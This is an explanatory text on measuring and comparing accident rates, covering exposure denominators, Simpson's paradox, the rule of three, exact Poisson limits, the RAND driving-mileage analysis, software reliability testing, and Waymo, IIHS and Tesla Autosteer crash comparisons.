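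The usual explanation for lower injury rates in cities with more cycling is that drivers learn to look out for cyclists when they meet more of them. But safer streets may also attract more cyclists, as when a city builds protected lanes. A city that overestimates how much its residents cycle will also seem to have both a lot of cycling and a low injury rate. A low rate per mile in a city full of bicycles is therefore weak evidence that its streets would be safe for a lone cyclist.

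### When every part gets worse and the total improves

When the mix of exposure changes, an overall rate can fall even though the rate for every type of exposure rises, or the reverse. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The table shows invented figures for a driverless fleet that expands onto freeways.

| | Million miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, city streets | 20 | 80 | 4.0 |
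| Year 1, freeways | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Year 1, total | 30 | 90 | 3.0 |
| Year 2, city streets | 20 | 88 | 4.4 |
| Year 2, freeways | 60 | 72 | 1.2 |
| Year 2, total | 80 | 160 | 2.0 |

The fleet's crash rate rose 10% on city streets and 20% on freeways, but its overall rate fell by a third, only because the fleet added 50 million miles of easier driving.

Applying the second year's rates to the first year's miles removes the effect of the mix. Twenty million city miles at 4.4 crashes per million and ten million freeway miles at 1.2 would have produced 100 crashes, or 3.3 per million miles. With the mix held constant, the fleet's crash rate rose 11%. The *RAVE Checklist* recommends the same kind of matching when an automated fleet and its human benchmark use different roads. Reporting each kind of road separately also works, but it leaves fewer crashes in each group and therefore larger chance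 errors.

The overall rate is sometimes the right one to use. If the freeway miles replaced city miles on the same journeys, passengers had fewer crashes on the way to work, and choosing the freeway made them safer. But the overall rate is not evidence that the company's software has become safer.

### Missing denominators

Often nobody has published the exposure data. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, for example, does not require companies to report how many miles their automated vehicles drive or how many hours they operate. Lin and colleagues point out that the crash reports therefore mix how a system behaves with how much it is used. The injury counts of companies B and C have the same weakness without their hours.

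Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues recommend that companies publish detailed mileage that researchers can match to the federal crash reports. As of December 2025, the only company they knew of that had done so for its driverless fleet was Waymo, where they all work, so they had an interest in making the point. Developers of AI systems face an even more basic choice, since dividing incidents by users or by messages could give very different rates.

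Researchers can sometimes estimate exposure from the crashes themselves, a method called induced exposure. They pick a type of crash that the safety system shouldn't affect and use the number of those crashes as a stand-in for miles. One study of automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists used the number of times cars with and without the system were struck from behind. Suppose cars with the system hit 60 pedestrians and are struck from behind 300 times, while cars without it hit 100 pedestrians and are struck from behind 250 times. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.4, so the system seems to halve the risk to pedestrians.

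The method fails if the system also changes how often the comparison crashes happen. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite later research that used real mileage and suggested that cars with automatic braking are struck from behind slightly less often. If the system reduced these strikes by 10%, an estimate based on the 300 strikes in the example would understate how far the cars had driven, and the system would really have cut the pedestrian risk by 55%. The problem is worse for driverless cars because the software controls everything the car does, so it is hard to find a type of crash it doesn't affect.

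### Crashes per mile and miles per crash

One crash per million miles and a million miles per crash are the same rate, but people tend to misjudge differences in the second form. The *RAVE Checklist* gives an example that Waymo quotes on its page. One automated system drives 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for its benchmark. Another drives 500,000, compared with 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further between crashes than their benchmarks, so the improvements look equal.

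In crashes per million miles, the first system's rate is 25% below its benchmark's (1 against 1.33), and the second's is 50% below (2 against 4). The second system therefore prevents two crashes per million miles, while the first prevents a third of one. Psychologists have found that people make the same mistake with fuel economy, comparing miles per gallon when they should compare gallons per mile.

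The choice of denominator also affects how large an improvement sounds. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012 to 2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021 to 2025. That is a 60% increase in flights per fatal accident, or a 37.5% decrease in fatal accidents per flight. The second figure is the share of fatal accidents avoided over the same number of flights.

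Crashes per mile are also easier to combine than miles per crash. If a car has two minor crashes and one serious crash per million miles, it has three crashes per million miles. The equivalent figures are 500,000 miles per minor crash and 1 million miles per serious crash, which can't simply be added to get the total of 333,333 miles per crash. If a fleet does half its driving at 1 million miles per crash and half at 100,000, it has 5.5 crashes per million miles, or one every 182,000 miles, but averaging the two figures would wrongly give 550,000. After a period without crashes, miles per crash is undefined, while the observed crash rate is zero.

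### Testing a denominator

Insurers have long had to choose a unit of exposure, because they set premiums by it. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite the actuaries' rule that an exposure base should be "directly proportional to expected loss." Few units meet that standard exactly, but it rules out some bad ones. The Shuttle's orbital miles, for example, have little to do with the launches and landings that killed people.

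The actuaries also want a measure that is objective and easy to verify. An odometer reading meets that standard fairly well, unlike a driver's guess about last year's mileage. It helps if someone who doesn't gain from a low rate records the exposure, or can at least check it. Errors in mileage can be as damaging as errors in the crash count, as they were in a well-known estimate of the safety of Tesla's Autosteer.

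Some denominators are easy to inflate. Suppose a roofing firm has eight injuries in 200,000 hours of work, and then takes over a company of a hundred clerks who never get hurt. Its injury rate falls from 8 to 4 per 200,000 hours, although every roofer is in as much danger as before. A driverless taxi company could similarly lower its crash rate by sending empty cars around quiet suburbs at night. Reporting separate rates for roofing and office work, or for trips with and without passengers, would avoid this distortion.

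Both sides of a comparison also need the same unit. Dividing Shuttle deaths by person-miles and road deaths by vehicle-miles would give 0.41 and 1.20, making the Shuttle seem almost three times as safe as driving. Using person-miles for both removes most of that advantage.

Finally, recalculating the comparison with another reasonable unit shows whether the result reverses. The National Safety Council, whose count of road deaths differs somewhat from the government's, found that US road deaths rose by 13% between 2015 and 2024. Deaths per mile rose by 7%, and deaths per registered vehicle by 1%. The conclusion that American roads became more dangerous therefore holds for all three measures, but any estimate of how much more dangerous needs to specify the unit.

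## Putting limits on a rate when there are few accidents or none

A chemical plant with no accidents in ten years has an observed accident rate of zero, but its true rate could be higher. An upper limit on the true rate is the highest rate at which ten years without an accident would not be surprising. The same reasoning can be used to put limits on the true rate when a plant has had one, two or ten accidents.

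### The rule of three

Suppose a system has a true rate of λ (lambda) accidents per hour and runs for n hours. The expected number of accidents is λn, so by the Poisson formula the probability of having none is e^(−λn). The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives λn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, which is very nearly 3, so

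λ = 3/n

This is the rule of three. The plant has had no accidents in ten years, so the 95% upper limit on its rate is 3/10, or 0.3 accidents a year. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the calculation and the 3 becomes 4.6.

In medicine, n is usually the number of patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. The paper states the rule for more than 30 patients. With ten patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

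*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. An agent as risky as the old one would have a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients. Showing that the new agent is no worse would take 2,000 patients without a serious reaction.

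### Exact limits for small counts

If a plant has had three accidents, the upper limit is the expected number at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the expected number at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Together they form a two-sided 95% interval.

One can find these limits by trial and error or with the chi-squared distribution, which most spreadsheets include. For a count of c, the lower limit is half the 2.5th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with 2c degrees of freedom. The upper limit is half the 97.5th percentile with 2(c + 1) degrees of freedom. The exact limits below come from a McGill University table, *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*. The last column gives the normal approximation, c ± 1.96√c.

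| Accidents | Exact 95% limits | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | −0.96 to 2.96 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | −0.77 to 4.77 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | −0.39 to 6.39 |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 0.62 to 9.38 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 3.80 to 16.20 |

Dividing the limits on a count by the exposure gives the limits on the rate. The limits for Company B's seven injuries are 2.81 and 14.42. It worked 980,000 hours, or 4.9 units of 200,000, so its observed rate is 1.4 injuries per 200,000 hours, but its true rate could be anywhere from 0.57 to 2.9. Waymo's three or so serious crashes in 271.3 million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles.

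The upper limit for zero accidents is 3.69 here, not 3, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end. Someone who only wants to know whether a system is safe enough can use the one-sided limit of 3, but they should choose it before seeing the accident record, since switching afterwards lowers the limit by about a fifth.

Exact 95% intervals are slightly too wide. *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* explains that they contain the true value more than 95% of the time. If the true expected number of accidents is 2, for example, the upper limit is never too low, because even a count of zero gives an upper limit of 3.69. For a safety claim, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

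The normal approximation errs in the other direction. With no accidents, its interval has zero width, which would imply that a plant is perfectly safe however briefly it was observed. With three accidents, the interval excludes an expected number of 8, although a plant with that expected number would have three or fewer accidents about 4% of the time. The approximation assumes a symmetric bell curve, but the Poisson distribution has a long right-hand tail when the mean is small. It also uses the same standard deviation at both limits. For three accidents this is 1.7, but the true figure is about 0.8 at the exact lower limit and 3.0 at the upper one. With 30 accidents, the approximation gives limits of 19.3 and 40.7, compared with exact limits of 20.2 and 42.8, which is close enough for most purposes.

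### How far a driverless car must drive

By 2016, Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million test miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock worked out how many miles such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Their benchmark was the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

They began with a fleet that never has a fatal crash. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, then n failure-free miles give a confidence of C = 1 − R^n that the car is at least that reliable. Solving for n gives

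n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 0.0000000109, the answer is 275 million miles. This is the rule of three in different notation, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is also 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. (Waymo had driven nearly that far by June 2026, but the figure applies only to a fleet without a single death.)

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of having none. Each death raises the distance required to pass. The one-sided 95% upper limits on the expected number of deaths are 4.74 after one death and 6.30 after two, so the fleet would need 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two.

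Estimating the death rate to within a chosen margin takes much longer. If x people die in n miles, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of (x ± 1.96√x)/n, and the margin as a share of the rate is δ = 1.96/√x. For an assumed death rate λ, the required distance is therefore

n = (1.96/δ)² / λ

A margin of 20% requires 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

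To show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, one has to control two kinds of error. The study should have only a small chance of declaring the fleet safer when it isn't, and a good chance of detecting a real improvement, which is its power. If H is the human rate and the fleet's true rate λ is lower by a share A, so that λ = (1 − A)H, the required distance is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

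The 1.645 sets the chance of a false claim at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. Detecting a 20% improvement would then take 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion miles, but gives the study only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement.

The same formulas give much shorter distances for injuries and crashes, which are far more common. The benchmarks are 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and the times are for a hundred cars.

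| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a 20% improvement with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

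Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before they release their cars. Fleet size is part of the obstacle. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks. But the public would be sharing the road with those cars before their safety had been shown.

Most of the study's caveats suggest that the test would need more miles. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly, although one year's deaths only estimate it, and the police miss many injuries and crashes. The death rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Their benchmark includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as the average for all vehicles, so excluding them would lower the human rate and lengthen the test. The formulas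 also treat each death as a separate event, although one crash can kill several people. However, a regulator who only wanted to show that the cars were not much worse than human drivers might need fewer miles.

### Large improvements need far fewer miles

The required distance depends heavily on how much safer the fleet really is. For a 5% improvement in the death rate, the formula gives 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous." For an 80% improvement, it gives 177 million miles.

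But 177 million miles can't be enough, since even a fleet with no deaths must drive 275 million miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers. The error comes from the normal approximation. Kalra and Paddock say the approximation needs more than 30 expected failures, but they apply the formula to improvements of up to 90%. For improvements above about 30%, the expected number of deaths over the distance the formula gives is less than 30. For an improvement of 80%, it is 0.4.

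Exact Poisson probabilities give longer distances for the same 5% chance of a false claim and at least 80% power.

| True improvement in the death rate | RAND formula | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 billion miles | about 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million |

Over 578 million miles, human drivers would have 6.3 deaths on average, and would have two or fewer only 5% of the time. A fleet that was 80% safer would have 1.26 deaths on average, and would have two or fewer 87% of the time. The study's rule would therefore be to call the fleet safer if it had at most two deaths. Showing an 80% improvement takes less than a twentieth of the miles needed to show a 20% improvement, and a fleet of a few thousand cars could drive that far within a year.

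### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter requirement. US aviation guidance describes a failure as extremely improbable if its probability is on the order of one in a billion or less. If that means one failure per billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion failure-free hours. Boeing counted 78.3 million jet flight-hours in 2025, so a program running on all those jets would need about 38 years to reach that total.

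In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli make the classic case that testing cannot establish such a rate before the software enters service. They first consider black-box testing, in which the tester feeds inputs to a program and checks the outputs without looking inside.

A program gives the same output whenever its inputs and internal state are the same, so it may seem odd to speak of its failure rate. But nobody knows when the inputs that trigger a fault will arrive. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and the program receives K inputs an hour, the probability of failure within t hours is about

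1 − e^(−Ktp)

This is the same model as for accidents at a constant rate.

Butler and Finelli take a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. If a laboratory runs n copies of the program at once, replaces any that fail, and stops after r failures, the test lasts 10 billion × r/n hours on average. Even if the laboratory stops at the first failure, the test takes far too long to be practical.

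| Copies running at once | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Stopping at the first failure is also a poor test. If the laboratory accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good program, it has a more than 50% chance of passing one that fails at ten times the acceptable rate. To cut that chance to about 1%, it has to wait for three failures, which takes an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies.

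Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't save enough time. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after its first repair to 0.0008 after its sixth. Butler and Finelli assume that the improvement continues at the same pace and calculate that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the last one by testing would take about 340,000 years because it would almost never cause a failure.

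Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use whichever output most of the versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together in about three runs in a trillion. But programmers often make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million test inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

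Testing can't show that the failures are independent at the level that matters. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, but two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. The engineers might then assume independence and calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

The argument applies only to critical software with extreme requirements. A shutdown system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually showed the system met this limit. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3,000 demands without a failure.

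### How a prior changes the answer

After a clean record, the rule of three gives a ceiling on the true rate but no estimate of it. A Bayesian analysis gives an estimate by combining the record with a prior. For Poisson counts, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

A gamma prior for the accident rate λ, with shape a and rate b, has mean a/b and carries roughly as much information as a record of a accidents in b units of exposure. The probability of x new accidents in n further units is proportional to λ^x e^(−λn). Multiplying the prior density by this probability adds the exponents, so the updated distribution is another gamma, with a + x in place of a and b + n in place of b. After a zero count, its mean is a/(b + n).

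Suppose a driverless fleet has covered 100 million miles without a death. A regulator with no reason to think the cars safer than human drivers started with a prior mean of one death per 100 million miles. The company's chief engineer, who had seen years of simulations, started with a mean of 0.1. Both used a = 1, for which the 95% upper limit is 3/(b + n).

| Deaths per 100 million miles | Regulator | Engineer |
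|---|---|---|
| Prior mean | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Mean after the clean record | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 95% upper limit after the clean record | 1.5 | 0.27 |

The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3. Both priors are reasonable, but the regulator's estimate is more than five times the engineer's. The clean record halved the regulator's estimate and barely changed the engineer's. After a billion miles without a death, their estimates would be 0.09 and 0.05, so the prior would matter much less.

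People sometimes try to avoid this problem with a "noninformative" prior, one that is supposed to express no opinion. Winkler and colleagues show that this fails for zero counts. For the new contrast agent, the 95% upper limit ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which of these priors they choose. These priors also assign a 50% probability to a reaction risk above 50%, which no radiologist would believe.

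Winkler and colleagues prefer an informed prior. Theirs has a mean of 0.15%, which was the old agent's risk, and gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 clean patients, the upper limit is 0.11% and the estimated risk is 0.022%. The estimate falls sevenfold because the prior already put most of its probability very close to zero. The old agent would probably have produced 167 clean patients too. A prior with the same mean but a = 1 would give an estimate of 0.12%, more than five times as high. When the count is zero, it therefore makes sense to publish the results under several priors, alongside the rule of three.

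It is also a mistake to treat the upper limit as a cautious estimate. When Smith's newborn daughter Casey tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, she was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. Smith and coauthors estimated the rate at 1 in 14,000, which put her chance at 5.3%. Relying on the upper limit would have made her parents and doctors less worried than they should have been.

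### When the tests do not match the use

All these calculations assume that the system will face the same conditions in future as in the record. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that this assumption is usually unwarranted for software. They imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will complete 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The rule of three would then put the chance of a failure in the next 24 hours at no more than about 0.2%, but the program is certain to fail the next day.

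In another of their examples, a program counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows, after 65,535 successful runs. They also mention the Ariane 5 rocket, where a change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software.

Defenders of statistical testing reply that these are misuses of the method. A valid test of date-dependent software has to sample all the dates on which people will use it, and Littlewood and Strigini call the failure to do so "a textbook mistake." Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, asks the tester to define a trial that starts in a known state and ends in a clear success or failure. The probability of success must be the same in every trial and not depend on earlier trials. In practice, this usually means resetting the program's memory for each trial, which would also stop the counter from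 overflowing. The tests must also match the mix of inputs the software will receive in use.

Nuclear shutdown systems nearly meet these conditions. They act rarely, engineers can reset them after each demand, and the industry has decades of experience with the situations that trigger them. Ladkin considers meeting the conditions close to infeasible for an operating system. The full sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown will probably never occur twice, so nobody can show that past and future use are alike.

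The defenders are right about the mathematics, but the critics have a good practical point. A tester can sample only the conditions she knows matter, and missing even a rare one can make the calculated limit far too low. Suppose a program runs for 300,000 hours without a failure, which gives an upper limit of one failure per 100,000 hours. In service, it spends 1% of its time in a mode that nobody tested, where it fails once every 100 hours. Its overall rate is then at least one failure per 10,000 hours, ten times the limit. More hours of the same testing would lower the calculated limit without revealing the problem.

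Software updates cause a similar difficulty. Daniels and Tudor insist that a reliability claim covers only the version tested, so any change restarts the count unless the developer can justify keeping the old data. On a strict reading, a driverless fleet that updated its software every month would need 275 million fatality-free miles each month. Adding up the miles from different versions is more practical, but it assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous.

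## Comparing the rate with a benchmark

If the benchmark is a fixed technical standard, the upper limit on the system's accident rate only has to be below it. If the benchmark is another observed rate, a fair comparison must allow for chance in both records and for differences in the conditions they cover.

### Testing whether two rates differ

Company B had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, and Company C had 24 in 6 million. Even if the two are equally safe, we don't know their shared true rate, so it is hard to say how many injuries to expect at each. The standard test therefore takes the total of 31 injuries as given and uses only how they were divided between the companies. B accounts for 14% of the combined hours, so if the true rates are equal, each injury has a 14% chance of being one of B's.

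B's count then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 31 tosses of a coin that lands heads 14% of the time. The chance of a count of seven or more is 13%, close to the earlier estimate of one in seven.

The same approach gives an interval for the ratio of the two rates. If C's true rate is λ and B's is θ times as high, the expected counts are θλn for B and λm for C, where n and m are their hours. The probability that a given injury is one of B's is therefore

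p = θn / (θn + m)

The unknown λ has cancelled, which is the reason for working with the split. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p / (1 − p)) × (m / n)

For 7 injuries out of 31, statistical software gives an exact 95% interval for p of 9.6% to 41.1%. The observed ratio is 1.8, and the corresponding interval for θ is 0.65 to 4.3, so B could be anywhere from a third safer than C to more than four times as dangerous.

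Waymo uses this binomial method to compare its cars with human drivers. Because the human records cover billions of miles, nearly all the chance error comes from Waymo's own count. In the company's example, which uses an earlier record of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, adding human miles hardly changes the interval once the benchmark covers more than 100 million miles. With a benchmark this large, one can treat the expected number of crashes as known and divide the exact Poisson limits by that number.

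### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death by the end of June 2026. They would have had about 58 at the human benchmark rate. Based on the exact limits for a count of three, the true rate is probably 85% to 99% lower than the benchmark, so luck can't explain the gap.

The results for single cities are much less certain. The table uses Waymo's published miles and rates.

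| City | Million miles | Expected serious crashes | Actual | Chance of so few at the human rate | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | under 1 in a billion | −99% to −78% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.004% | −100% to −63% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.08% | −100% to −41% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 2.8% | −100% to +3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% | −100% to +94% |

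Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but only the Los Angeles figure is strong evidence. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no serious crashes about 15% of the time. Waymo says its charts include only cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison, but no result in Atlanta could have shown a significant reduction in serious crashes, because even a count of zero is significant in a two-sided test only if at least 3.69 crashes were expected. Atlanta does have enough data on crashes with any injury, with 7 observed and about 56 expected.

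Austin's count of zero serious crashes is statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but narrowly misses in a two-sided one. The count could also easily change, because Waymo doesn't classify a crash as serious until it obtains the police report. One late report of a serious crash in Austin would raise the chance of a count that low at the benchmark rate from 2.8% to 13%. The overall result is much less sensitive to late reports. Ten of them would bring the total to only 13 serious crashes, against a benchmark of 58.

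### Too few miles to compare deaths

At RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would have died over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The three serious crashes in Waymo's comparison include any fatal ones, so at most three crashes in the comparison killed someone, apart from any still awaiting a police report.

With no deaths, the fleet's true death rate could still be up to 1.25 times the human rate. With three, it could be anywhere from one-fifth to three times the human rate. It would take eight deaths to show that the fleet was deadlier than human drivers, and no count could yet show with a two-sided 95% interval that it was less deadly.

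RAND's benchmark is also a poor comparison for these miles because it covers the whole country, including freeways and rural roads. Waymo has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes and plans to use them once it has driven enough miles. For now, its record supports a strong claim about serious crashes as a group, but it isn't enough to support any claim about deaths alone.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

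Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then adjusts for location by dividing each area into small map cells and weighting each cell's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

Suppose human drivers in a county have six crashes per million miles downtown and two elsewhere, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. If a taxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix of driving would average 5.2 crashes per million miles. A fleet with a rate of 3.6 looks 20% worse than the county average but is 31% better than the benchmark weighted by where the fleet drives.

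The benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco therefore accounts for 54% of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers, although it accounts for only 30% of Waymo's miles. An error in that benchmark would affect the estimated overall reduction in injury crashes more than an error in any other. But even if the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, correcting it would lower the estimated reduction only from 82% to about 75%.

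The weighting doesn't account for the time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't give night driving its own benchmark. If its taxis do an unusually large share of their driving at night, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates their safety advantage.

Vehicle age also affects the comparison, since Waymo's cars are newer than most. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo describes on its page, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than human-driven models from 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 20% fewer claims than human-driven vehicles overall, so vehicle age explains little of Waymo's advantage.

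The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo uses an alert, sober driver as a standard in its research on avoiding collisions, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while alert and sober. Suppose drunk drivers drive 2% of the miles and have 20% of the injury crashes. The rate for everyone else is then 18% below the average, and Waymo's reduction is 78% relative to that group, compared with 82% relative to all drivers.

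The average driver is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know how replacing typical human driving would affect its hospitals. A careful driver who never drinks should compare Waymo's taxis with similar drivers. If the service mainly replaced trips home from bars, the average crash rate would be too low a benchmark, and the benefit would be larger than Waymo's figures suggest.

### The insurers' study

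Waymo chose the methods in its own comparison, so an outside study is valuable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crashes that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. After removing hundreds of duplicate records, the researchers dropped about a quarter of the reported crashes and kept 736. They excluded reports in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred.

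Most of these 736 crashes were too minor to appear in human crash data. The researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, including 89 that involved Waymo cars. In 64 of those 89, the car had no human driver.

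The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which had published its driverless mileage, about 50 million miles. Its rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places, which implies that human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over that distance. The interval for the reduction, accounting only for chance, is roughly 59% to 75%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

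The result depends heavily on the sorting, so a strict reviewer and a lenient one could reach quite different results. If Waymo's driverless cars had the same share of all 736 crashes as of those that passed, they would have had about 296 crashes, 48% more than the 200 for human drivers. The most likely error probably makes Waymo look worse, because real drivers often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

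In Austin, where Waymo began limited operation in 2024, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS notes that the sample was small. For example, five crashes when 4.8 were expected would also be 4% higher, but would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 66% below the human rate to 143% above it. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and had about 11 injury crashes, compared with 68 expected.

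The results for San Francisco are harder to reconcile. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The figures cover different years, and IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. These differences may explain the gap, so anyone who quotes a figure for San Francisco should name the type of crash. The two studies are also not fully independent, since both rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

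### Missing miles in the Autosteer study

In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck in Florida, and the driver died. NHTSA investigated, and its *ODI Resume* (2017) closed the case without finding a defect. It also claimed that, among 43,781 Teslas, the rate of crashes with an airbag deployment had dropped by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane.

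Tesla promoted the finding (Insurance Journal, 2019). Nobody could check it because NHTSA had not published the number of crashes or the miles driven. Quality Control Systems, a small data-analysis firm in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017. NHTSA refused because it said releasing them would harm Tesla's competitive position. The firm sued and received the data in November 2018.

The totals matched the claim. NHTSA counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it, or 1.33 and 0.81 per million miles. The rate after Autosteer was 39% lower, with an interval of about 21% to 52%, and chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. These totals alone would have seemed like strong evidence.

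Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) traced the problem to the odometer readings. Tesla had supplied a car's last reading before Autosteer was installed and its first reading afterwards, but often one or both were missing, or the two were far apart.

| Readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
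|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and equal | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

In the third and fourth rows, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before Autosteer but no miles, because it treated missing mileage as zero. This made driving without Autosteer look more dangerous. If we leave out those two rows, the reduction shrinks from 39% to 11%.

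The cars in the second row drove about 59 million miles between the two readings, and NHTSA left out all of those miles. If the cars drove all of them after Autosteer was installed, their crash rate fell by 77% with Autosteer, but if they drove all of them before, it rose by about 60%. Splitting the miles evenly between the two periods and adding the cars in the first row gives a crash rate 4% higher with Autosteer.

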